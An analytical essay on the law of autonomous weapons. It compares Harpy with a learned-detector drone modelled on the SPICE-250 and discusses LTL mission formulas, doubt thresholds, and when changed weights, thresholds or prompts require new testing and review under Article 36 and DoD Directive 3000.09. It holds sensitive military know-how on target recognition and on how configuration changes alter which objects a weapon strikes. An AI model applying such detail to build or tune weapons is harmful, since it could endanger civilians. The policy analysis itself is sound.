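When someone launches an autonomous weapon to look for a type of target, there is no particular object to single out yet. Sari concludes that the operator can't complete the duty at launch and that the weapon has to perform part of it.

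A mission formula can record the legal characterisation of a target, since a clause such as G(engage → vehicle) names the category that someone approved. But LTL can't refer to individual objects, so the formula can't single out a particular target. Even with a perfect detector, proving that the system satisfies the formula would not show that the weapon had verified the object it hit. A logic that refers to individual objects, such as TQTL, would come closer to what Article 57 requires.

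### Harpy and a weapon that learns what targets look like

Sari compares two weapons to see who performs each part of the duty. Harpy, from Israel Aerospace Industries, attacks air-defence radars. Its users choose an area before launch but do not have to know where any radar is. Harpy flies to the area, circles there and searches for radar signals. It compares each signal with a stored library of known hostile systems, dives onto the transmitter if the signal matches, and aborts if the signal stops.

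Sari models the other weapon on the SPICE-250, a guided munition from the Israeli company Rafael that uses deep learning to recognise targets in camera images. In standard use, an operator picks the target type and assigns each weapon a particular target before release. Sari describes a hypothetical, more autonomous version that searches an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns, ranks the ones it finds, and tracks one until it strikes. Rafael has reportedly said it might add automatic selection of a secondary target.

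| Part of the duty | Harpy | Weapon modelled on SPICE-250 |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The weapon senses radar signals in its area | The weapon searches its area with a camera and detects candidates |
| Assessing reliability | The weapon matches signals against a library, at a level of certainty that people set | The weapon matches images against learned features, at a level of certainty that people set |
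| Legal characterisation | People, before launch | People, before launch, unless the weapon adjusts its own profile |
| Individuation | The weapon, which strikes as soon as it has a match | The weapon, which also has to keep track of the object until it strikes |

The division of labour is similar, but the two weapons rely on different kinds of evidence. Harpy confirms its target by detecting a hostile radar signal, the feature that defines the category. The camera-guided weapon uses proxy features, so its reliability depends on how well those features correspond to the legal category. If the detector has learned to recognise military trucks mainly by their canvas covers, a match is direct evidence of a canvas cover but only indirect evidence of a lawful target.

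The contrast may be slightly overstated, because a signal can identify a type of radar without showing who operates it. A captured radar would still match, so people have to supply the information that radars of this type in this area belong to the enemy. Still, an air-defence radar contributes to the fighting by sending out signals, while a canvas cover contributes almost nothing. Engineers can also check a signal library entry by entry, but they have no comparable way to check a network's weights.

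Both weapons could carry out a mission with the clause G(engage → target). The clause is written the same way whether a signal library or a trained network determines when "target" is true, so people who read only the formula could not tell which of Sari's two cases they were approving.

### How certain a match has to be

The Protocol also contains a presumption of civilian status in cases of doubt. Sari argues that a weapon implements this rule if it holds fire whenever its confidence in a match is below a set level. Whether that level is acceptable is then a question about the system's programming.

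Armies differ on how much certainty they require. As Sari reports, the British manual gives the benefit of the doubt only in cases of "substantial doubt". Norway's allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, and the French and Spanish manuals require reasonable certainty.

A score threshold can't guarantee any of these levels by itself. The detector in the earlier example reports 90% of military trucks and 3% of civilian vehicles, so a report is more likely right than wrong only if the area has fewer than 30 civilian vehicles per military truck.

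The area in that example had 40, so an attack based on the report alone would fail the Norwegian standard. On a road with equal numbers of trucks and civilian vehicles, the same detector with the same threshold would easily meet it. If "reasonable certainty" meant 90%, the limit would be about three civilian vehicles per truck. An operator who sets the threshold therefore also relies on an assumption about the traffic.

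The score may also measure the wrong kind of doubt. A detector could give both lorries a score of 0.99, although the legal doubt is about their cargo.

### Profiles that change during the mission

Rafael advertises that its weapon learns the characteristics of a target type. Sari writes that if this means the weapon adjusts its own profile or level of certainty, the distinction between applying a legal category and remaking it becomes unclear. But Rafael's press release refers to learning "ahead of the strike", which may only mean ordinary training before launch.

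In 2019, Moyes considered the possibility that a system might construct its own target profiles. Germany had proposed a definition that covered roughly only such systems. Moyes thought the definition was an unsatisfactory starting point for the talks but could serve as a boundary in regulation. Article 36 proposed a ban on weapons that could change the conditions under which they apply force. The ICRC warns that a weapon whose functioning changes after activation may be indiscriminate by nature, because its user can't predict what it will do.

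It isn't always obvious whether a profile has changed. In Zhang and colleagues' remedy for missing class names, the operator's phrase and all the weights stay the same, but the rest of the vocabulary varies from image to image. An engineer could still call this a single fixed but very complicated profile, because the same image always produces the same result.

Unlike a detector fixed before launch, one that keeps learning in flight could classify a lorry at two o'clock differently because of images of ten tractors it saw at noon. One practical test would be whether the result for one object depends on what the weapon has learned from other objects since launch. If it does, the weapon will strike using a profile that testers could not have examined before the mission.

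### People choose the category and the weapon applies it

Sari describes a widespread working assumption that autonomous weapons match what they sense against a profile their operators have defined, rather than defining their own target sets. He cites another legal scholar, Marco Sassòli, who accepts that planners may be far from the attack in time and place, provided they define the parameters and make sure the weapon has the information it needs to apply them.

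The claim that people set the target profile in advance is close to the truth for Harpy. With a learned detector, people choose the class name, the training images and the threshold, but training produces most of the parameters. A defender of the claim could answer that officers have never defined such parameters for soldiers either, since soldiers also learn what trucks look like from examples, not from a written description.

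But a soldier usually has some idea why the commander wants the trucks destroyed, and might hold fire after noticing hay on the trailer. A detector has only the label, so the position is convincing about who chose the category but much weaker about who set the conditions that trigger an attack.

A mission formula is good evidence that people set the target category in advance. It is a readable record that particular people chose "military truck" instead of "vehicle" and put ambulances off limits, and a court could hold them to those choices. However, it does not record which objects the detector counts as military trucks, so it would not reveal that the drone had counted a farmer's tractor as one.

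### The user never knew what the weapon would strike

The ICRC's objection applies even to a profile that everyone understands. Because the weapon fires at whatever matches the profile, its user can't know who or what it will strike, or exactly when and where. The ICRC also holds that humans must determine whether an attack is lawful and may not delegate this to a machine. Commanders therefore have to assess every possible strike in advance, for the whole area and time in which the weapon is active. To make this feasible, the ICRC wants strict limits on the types of target, the area and the duration, and wants such weapons used only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.

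The ICRC lets machines perform technical tasks, but Sari objects that matching an object to a profile at a required level of confidence already mixes factual and legal judgements. He adds that nobody can classify a particular object before the weapon has found it. If humans had to make every legal assessment themselves, he argues, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, a conclusion that neither the ICRC nor most states accept.

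The ICRC's demand to assess all possible strikes suggests an answer. A person can sometimes verify a general statement without examining each case:

for every object x, if the weapon strikes x, then x is a military objective.

If a commander knows that every radar in Harpy's area belongs to the enemy's air defences, they know that whichever radar Harpy finds does too. This may stop being true when circumstances change, which is a good reason to limit how long the weapon stays active. This reasoning seems to work for Harpy in a well-understood area.

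With a learned detector, the commander would have to know about every object in the area that the detector might mistake for a truck. Keeping the weapon away from civilians and their property is a more realistic safeguard. A false detection would then lead to a strike on rocks or scrub, and people could know this without understanding the network.

A mission formula can enforce the limits on area and duration better than it can define a target, because clauses such as G(engage → inside_area) contain no learned predicate. These clauses do not establish that the area is free of civilians.

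Civilian harm creates a similar timing problem. The law forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and Sari points out that nobody can judge this before knowing the actual target. He describes three ways to comply. The weapon can hand the decision back to a human, which takes time. Designers can automate the judgement, which almost everyone considers beyond current AI. Or the weapon can break off the attack whenever civilians are at risk, which makes it less useful.

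Breaking off an attack is the easiest of these to write as a clause, G(civilian_near → ¬engage), but "civilian_near" would be another learned predicate, as vulnerable to missed detections as "ambulance".

### Keeping deep learning out of target recognition

Some critics would accept a target profile but not a learned one. Hughes concludes that fully autonomous weapons should not use deep learning to recognise targets unless the algorithms can understand context and explain their decisions. Article 36 would prohibit weapons if people can't effectively understand the conditions under which they apply force. The ICRC would prohibit weapons if people can't sufficiently understand, predict or explain their functioning and effects. A weapon with a large neural network is an obvious candidate for both bans, though neither mentions deep learning.

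Moyes asks that commanders understand what falls within the target profile. Most current detectors would probably fail a stricter requirement that commanders know which visual cues the network uses. Without explaining the network's weights, testers could go some way towards meeting Moyes's requirement by cataloguing which objects the detector does and does not report, including ones that resemble targets, such as tractors. But a catalogue made in one region may be a poor guide to another, as Fang and colleagues' tests in Utah suggest.

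Sari cites the legal scholar Diego Mauri, who replies that this kind of objection is ultimately technological, so advances in machine learning may overcome it. His reply seems right about mistaking a tractor for a truck, but it is less convincing about the two lorries, because the image does not contain the relevant fact.

The ICRC also says that generalised profiles are poorly suited to objects that become military objectives only through their use or purpose, because the status of these objects depends on contextual cues. A ban limited to such objects would still let a learned detector look for tanks, which are military objectives by nature, but not for ordinary lorries.

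These critics think a mission formula could make matters worse, because people who find it easy to read may assume that they understand the whole weapon. The June 2026 text calls for critical functions to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable". An investigator could use the formula to explain why the drone was free to attack once "vehicle" was true, but would still have to examine the network to explain why "vehicle" was true.

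### Leaving the matter to existing law

Sari's paper presents a more careful version of Russia's claim that existing law is enough. He argues that nothing in Article 57 reserves verification for humans, and that the test is whether a machine can perform each part of it to the standard the law sets for people. If a human could feasibly verify a target with more confidence than the machine, the duty to do everything feasible generally requires the human to do it.

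Sometimes, however, involving a human would take so long that the military advantage would disappear. Sari thinks the law then permits a machine to perform all four parts, provided that it can verify targets above the threshold of doubt and the military benefit outweighs the likely humanitarian harm.

This argument works only if commanders know how well the detector performs where they mean to use it. The manufacturer may have tested it on other terrain and with a different mix of vehicles. The law also sets no agreed figure for acceptable performance, so two armies could reach different conclusions from the same measurements.

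Supporters can fairly reply that the law tolerates the same vagueness about soldiers, whose error rates hardly anyone measures. A detector's error rate is easier to measure, but drones with the same network will tend to make the same mistakes, so a mistake that testing misses could affect a whole fleet.

The June text also provides that responsibility can't pass from people to machines, and a mission formula can help show who is responsible. Suppose a drone attacks a tractor under a formula that permits attacks on a "vehicle". If "vehicle" was meant to cover every kind of vehicle, the people who approved the mission chose too broad a category. If it was meant to cover only military trucks, the detector made an error, or someone wrongly judged the detector good enough for that area. An investigator would need other records to find out which meaning was intended.

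## What has to be tested and reviewed again when the model, the threshold or the wording changes?

Anyone who judges a detector good enough for an area relies on tests of one version, with one threshold and one list of names. Suppose an approved mission file contains the running formula, and an open-vocabulary detector with the prompt "military truck" and a threshold of 0.5 now sets the truth value of "vehicle". The detector's list of names also includes "ambulance" and "tractor". No clause uses "tractor", but including it gives the detector a better label for a tractor than "military truck".

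After the approval, developers install new weights. A designer lowers the threshold to 0.4, an operator replaces "military truck" with "army lorry", and someone tidies up the vocabulary by deleting "tractor". The formula is the same as before, character for character, but the extension of "vehicle" may be quite different:

| Change | Can "vehicle" become true of new things? | Can it stop being true of old ones? |
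|---|---|---|
| New weights | Yes | Yes |
| Lower threshold | Yes | No |
| "Army lorry" for "military truck" | Yes | Yes |
| "Tractor" deleted, early-fusion detector | Yes | Yes |
| "Tractor" deleted, detector that scores each name separately | No | No |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 is the easiest change to check. Any object that scores at least 0.5 also scores at least 0.4, so the change only adds objects that score at least 0.4 but less than 0.5. If the testers kept the raw scores from their earlier tests, they can list these objects without running the detector again, and a person can look at each one. If they kept only the truth values, they have to repeat the whole run.

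This shortcut doesn't work when the weights change, because new weights can move any object across the threshold in either direction and can also change the results for the "ambulance" predicate.

### When a modified weapon counts as a new one

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit using it in some or all circumstances. The review covers the weapon's normal or expected use, so the reviewers must be able to anticipate what it will do.

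The ICRC holds that states must review a weapon again after a modification that alters its function or effects. For an autonomous weapon, this includes any change in functioning, such as through machine learning, that affects how it selects or engages targets. The cause of the change does not matter under this test, so a new threshold can require a review just as retraining can.

Changing the wording to a synonym requires a legal review only if it changes what the detector reports, and nobody can know that without testing it. The technical test therefore has to come before the decision about whether a legal review is due. A force that skips the test because the new wording looks harmless is also deciding, without evidence, that no legal review is needed.

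CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. On that view, changing a model's weights creates a new version of the weapon, even if the aircraft and warhead stay the same. This approach fits learned detectors well, although it would give lawyers far more to review.

Two texts from the UN talks also give some support for retesting a changed model. A 2021 draft by the expert group's chair, which the ICRC cites, called for reviewers to fully understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations, and mentioned self-learning as a possible source of unpredictability. The June 2026 rolling text calls for critical functions to be predictable and reliable, and tests of the old weights can't show that a model with new weights meets that standard.

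### The American rules

The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but its Department of Defense sets rules for modified weapons in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered the directive updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, described the update as still pending in late July. The deadline passed on 3 September and no new version seems to be public, so the rules below are those of January 2023.

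The directive treats testing and approval separately. It requires appropriate new testing for "any further changes to the system" after a weapon's initial operational tests, to ensure that critical safety features have not degraded. New weights are plainly a change to the system, but the directive does not define "critical safety features". Testers could confirm that the drone still respects its area boundary and obeys an order to abort without counting how many tractors it now accepts as targets.

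The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) summarises the rule as requiring new tests after any change to the system's "operating state", for example due to machine learning. The clause does not mention machine learning, and the directive defines an operating state as a variable or vector that reflects the system's status. In the example mission, the operating states would most naturally be "waiting" and "released". New weights add no state and no new transition between these two, though they can make the drone much more likely to move from one to the other. The general phrase "any further changes" is therefore a firmer basis for retesting a retrained detector than the clauses about operating states.

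Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A modified version needs their approval again if its algorithms, missions, environments, target sets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from the approved ones, enough to put it outside the earlier approval.

The rule refers to *intended* target sets. If a retrained detector starts accepting tractors, its intended target set is unchanged, because nobody intended that. It would need new approval only if the new weights made the algorithm substantially different, and the directive gives no measure of that.

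| Change | New tests under the directive? | New senior approval? |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | Yes | Only if the algorithms differ substantially |
| Lower threshold | Yes, on a natural reading | Unlikely |
| "Army lorry" for "military truck" | Unclear | Unlikely, since the intended targets are the same |
| "Tractor" deleted | Unclear | Unlikely, for the same reason |

It is unclear whether a change of wording counts as a change to the system, because a developer could say that the prompt field exists for operators to type in, so typing in it is ordinary use. Another provision partly answers this by requiring commanders to use these weapons in a manner consistent with their testing. If all the tests had "tractor" on the list, a flight without it is hard to call consistent.

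The directive also requires a legal review when a service intends to modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, and does not set a minimum size for the modification. The White House memorandum requires the government to ensure that no company can "materially modify" an AI system that the armed forces depend on without federal knowledge and approval. A supplier therefore shouldn't be able to send out new weights unannounced, unless it can argue that the change is not material.

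None of these rules sets a pass mark, although the directive requires "rigorous" testing of AI. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the directive lacks specific testing protocols for AI, and describes a defence bill that would write some of the directive's testing rules into law.

### How long new evidence takes

Under the directive, officials must also verify before fielding that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Ukraine adds to its training data daily. This doesn't show how often drones in the field receive new weights, but developers are unlikely to want to wait a year to use the new data.

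Outsiders can't compare this pace with the time senior approval takes. The directive sets no deadline for the officials, and DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that the Pentagon would not discuss which weapons had been through the process. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive senior approval in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver clause does not cover the separate testing rules. The Congressional Research Service reports that Congress must now be notified of any waiver.

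Testing time can be estimated from the false-trigger limit in the original approval. Suppose the approval required that the drone have less than a 1% chance of a false trigger in an hour over empty roads. If the true chance were 1%, the probability of 299 hours without a false trigger would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. Testers therefore need 299 hours without a false trigger to show with 95% confidence that the detector meets the requirement.

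At one look per second, 299 hours of footage contain about 1.08 million frames. If the footage already exists and a computer processes 100 frames per second, testing a new set of weights takes about three hours. Moving the drone to a region with different roads and weather would require new footage, which would take one camera more than twelve days of continuous filming. The calculation also assumes that the hours are independent, which 299 hours over the same road would not be.

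If developers study the test footage on which one version failed and train the next version to get it right, that footage has become training data, and passing the same test is much weaker evidence that the new version works. Someone other than the developers therefore has to hold back a set of footage that the developers never see.

Testers can save labour by running the old and new versions on the same images and checking only the objects on which they disagree. Finding the disagreements doesn't require labels, so testers can use raw footage from the area where the drone will fly. People then judge perhaps a hundred objects instead of thousands. This comparison suits frequent updates, but it can't reveal a mistake that both versions make, so it only supplements a full test of the approved version.

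### A target type that nobody has reviewed

The four changes do not alter the intended target class. But an operator who learns during a mission that the enemy has mounted rockets on ordinary lorries could type "lorry with rocket tubes", which would create a class that no tester or lawyer has seen.

Under the directive, the new phrase looks like a change to the intended target set. If the earlier approval covered only military trucks, the phrase would need senior approval before formal development and again before fielding. Officials could avoid these further approvals by approving a broad target set from the start, such as "military equipment". The phrase would then fall within the approval, but nobody would know which objects the detector accepts when given it. A legal reviewer also could not anticipate the weapon's behaviour, as the ICRC requires, for every phrase an operator might think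 of.

An armed force could restrict operators to a list of tested names. With an early-fusion detector, however, it would have to test combinations of names, because each name can affect the results for the others. A list of 20 names allows 1,048,575 different vocabularies. Giving the detector all 20 names on every flight would leave only one vocabulary to test, but operators would lose most of the benefit of an open-vocabulary detector. They could not add a new object, such as the rocket lorry, until the list was next updated.

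Testing each phrase when the operator types it would keep more of the flexibility. The software could run the new phrase on a stored library of images from the region and show the operator every match. The library may well contain no rocket lorries, but only false positives can break the attack clause, and testers can look for those with pictures of civilian vehicles, which are easy to collect. A newly typed prohibition, such as "school bus", is harder to test because it fails when the software misses a school bus, and measuring how often that happens requires pictures of school buses.

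By the earlier arithmetic, a phrase that accepts none of 299 different civilian vehicles probably accepts fewer than 1% of them. In the earlier example of an area with 200 civilian vehicles, this could still mean two false detections. An operator in a hurry may also keep rewording the phrase until one version passes the test. If ten wordings each accept 1% of civilian vehicles and their errors are unrelated, there is about a 40% chance that at least one passes by luck. Real synonyms share many of their errors, which would lower that chance. The software should still count the attempts and require more evidence after each failure.

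A person could instead confirm each target before the drone fires. This is the most direct remedy for an untested phrase, since someone looks at the actual object. Confirmation needs a radio link, which the enemy can jam, and an attentive operator. In the area with 5 trucks and 200 civilian vehicles, the operator would see about ten detections and should reject six. An operator who wrongly approved a tenth of the false detections would cause an average of 0.6 strikes on civilian vehicles per area.

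Confirmation also changes the weapon's legal category in the United States. Under the directive, choosing a type of target, even a particular model of tank, does not count as selecting a target. If the operator selects each individual vehicle, the weapon is semi-autonomous and needs no senior approval, though the testing rules still apply. But Tan points out that some weapons able to operate autonomously are semi-autonomous only because of policy. An order could remove the confirmation step without any change to the software. The weapon would then need senior approval as an autonomous one, and there would be no test results for the phrases that operators had typed until then.

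For a drone with a reliable link, having a person confirm detections seems the best way to handle a new phrase, and a quick test against local images would leave that person fewer false detections to reject. A drone that must work without a link should fly only with a vocabulary that testers have examined as a whole.

### What a mission record has to contain

If a strike goes wrong, investigators have to find out which of these choices led to it. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, conclude that lawful use presupposes the ability to trace a weapon's operation and effects back to the people responsible. The directive requires technologies and data sources that the relevant personnel can audit, which Scharre (2023) identified as a new requirement in the 2023 text. For a learned predicate, an audit needs at least the following:

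| Item | What to keep | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The weights themselves, not just a version number | Retraining can change the class under the same name |
| Threshold | Its value for each class, and the rule that turns detections into true or false | An object with a score of 0.45 counts at 0.4 but not at 0.5 |
| Exact wording | The prompt as the detector received it, including any words the software added | Equivalent phrases can match different objects |
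| Full vocabulary | Every name supplied, including those that no clause uses | A deleted name can change the score of another |
| Operating conditions | Sensor, height, light, weather, area and expected traffic | Error rates and precision depend on them |
| Test data | The images, their labels and the annotators' instructions | The labels determine what counts as an error |
| Error rates | The full confusion matrix with the underlying counts, and how long errors last | An average hides the errors that matter to a clause |

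An investigator who has the weights, threshold, wording and vocabulary can run an image from the flight through the same detector and get the same truth value, so the drone also has to store or transmit its images. When a score is very close to the threshold, the truth value may also depend on the chip and the numerical software, so the record should include them. The investigator can use the test data and error rates to estimate what else the detector would have accepted under similar conditions.

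The record should also describe the target class in ordinary language, as the approvers understood it, and include their decisions on borderline cases such as a burnt-out truck. An investigator can then tell a detector error from a badly chosen category.

Suppose the drone in the approved mission attacks a farmer's tractor after all four changes. The investigator can replay the image with all sixteen combinations of the old and new settings. Perhaps the tractor scores 0.30 for the truck prompt when "tractor" is on the list and 0.47 when it is not, regardless of the weights and wording. Neither score makes "vehicle" true at the old threshold of 0.5, and only 0.47 does at the new threshold of 0.4. The strike therefore required both the deletion of "tractor" and the lower threshold. Different people made these two changes, and each change might have passed as minor.
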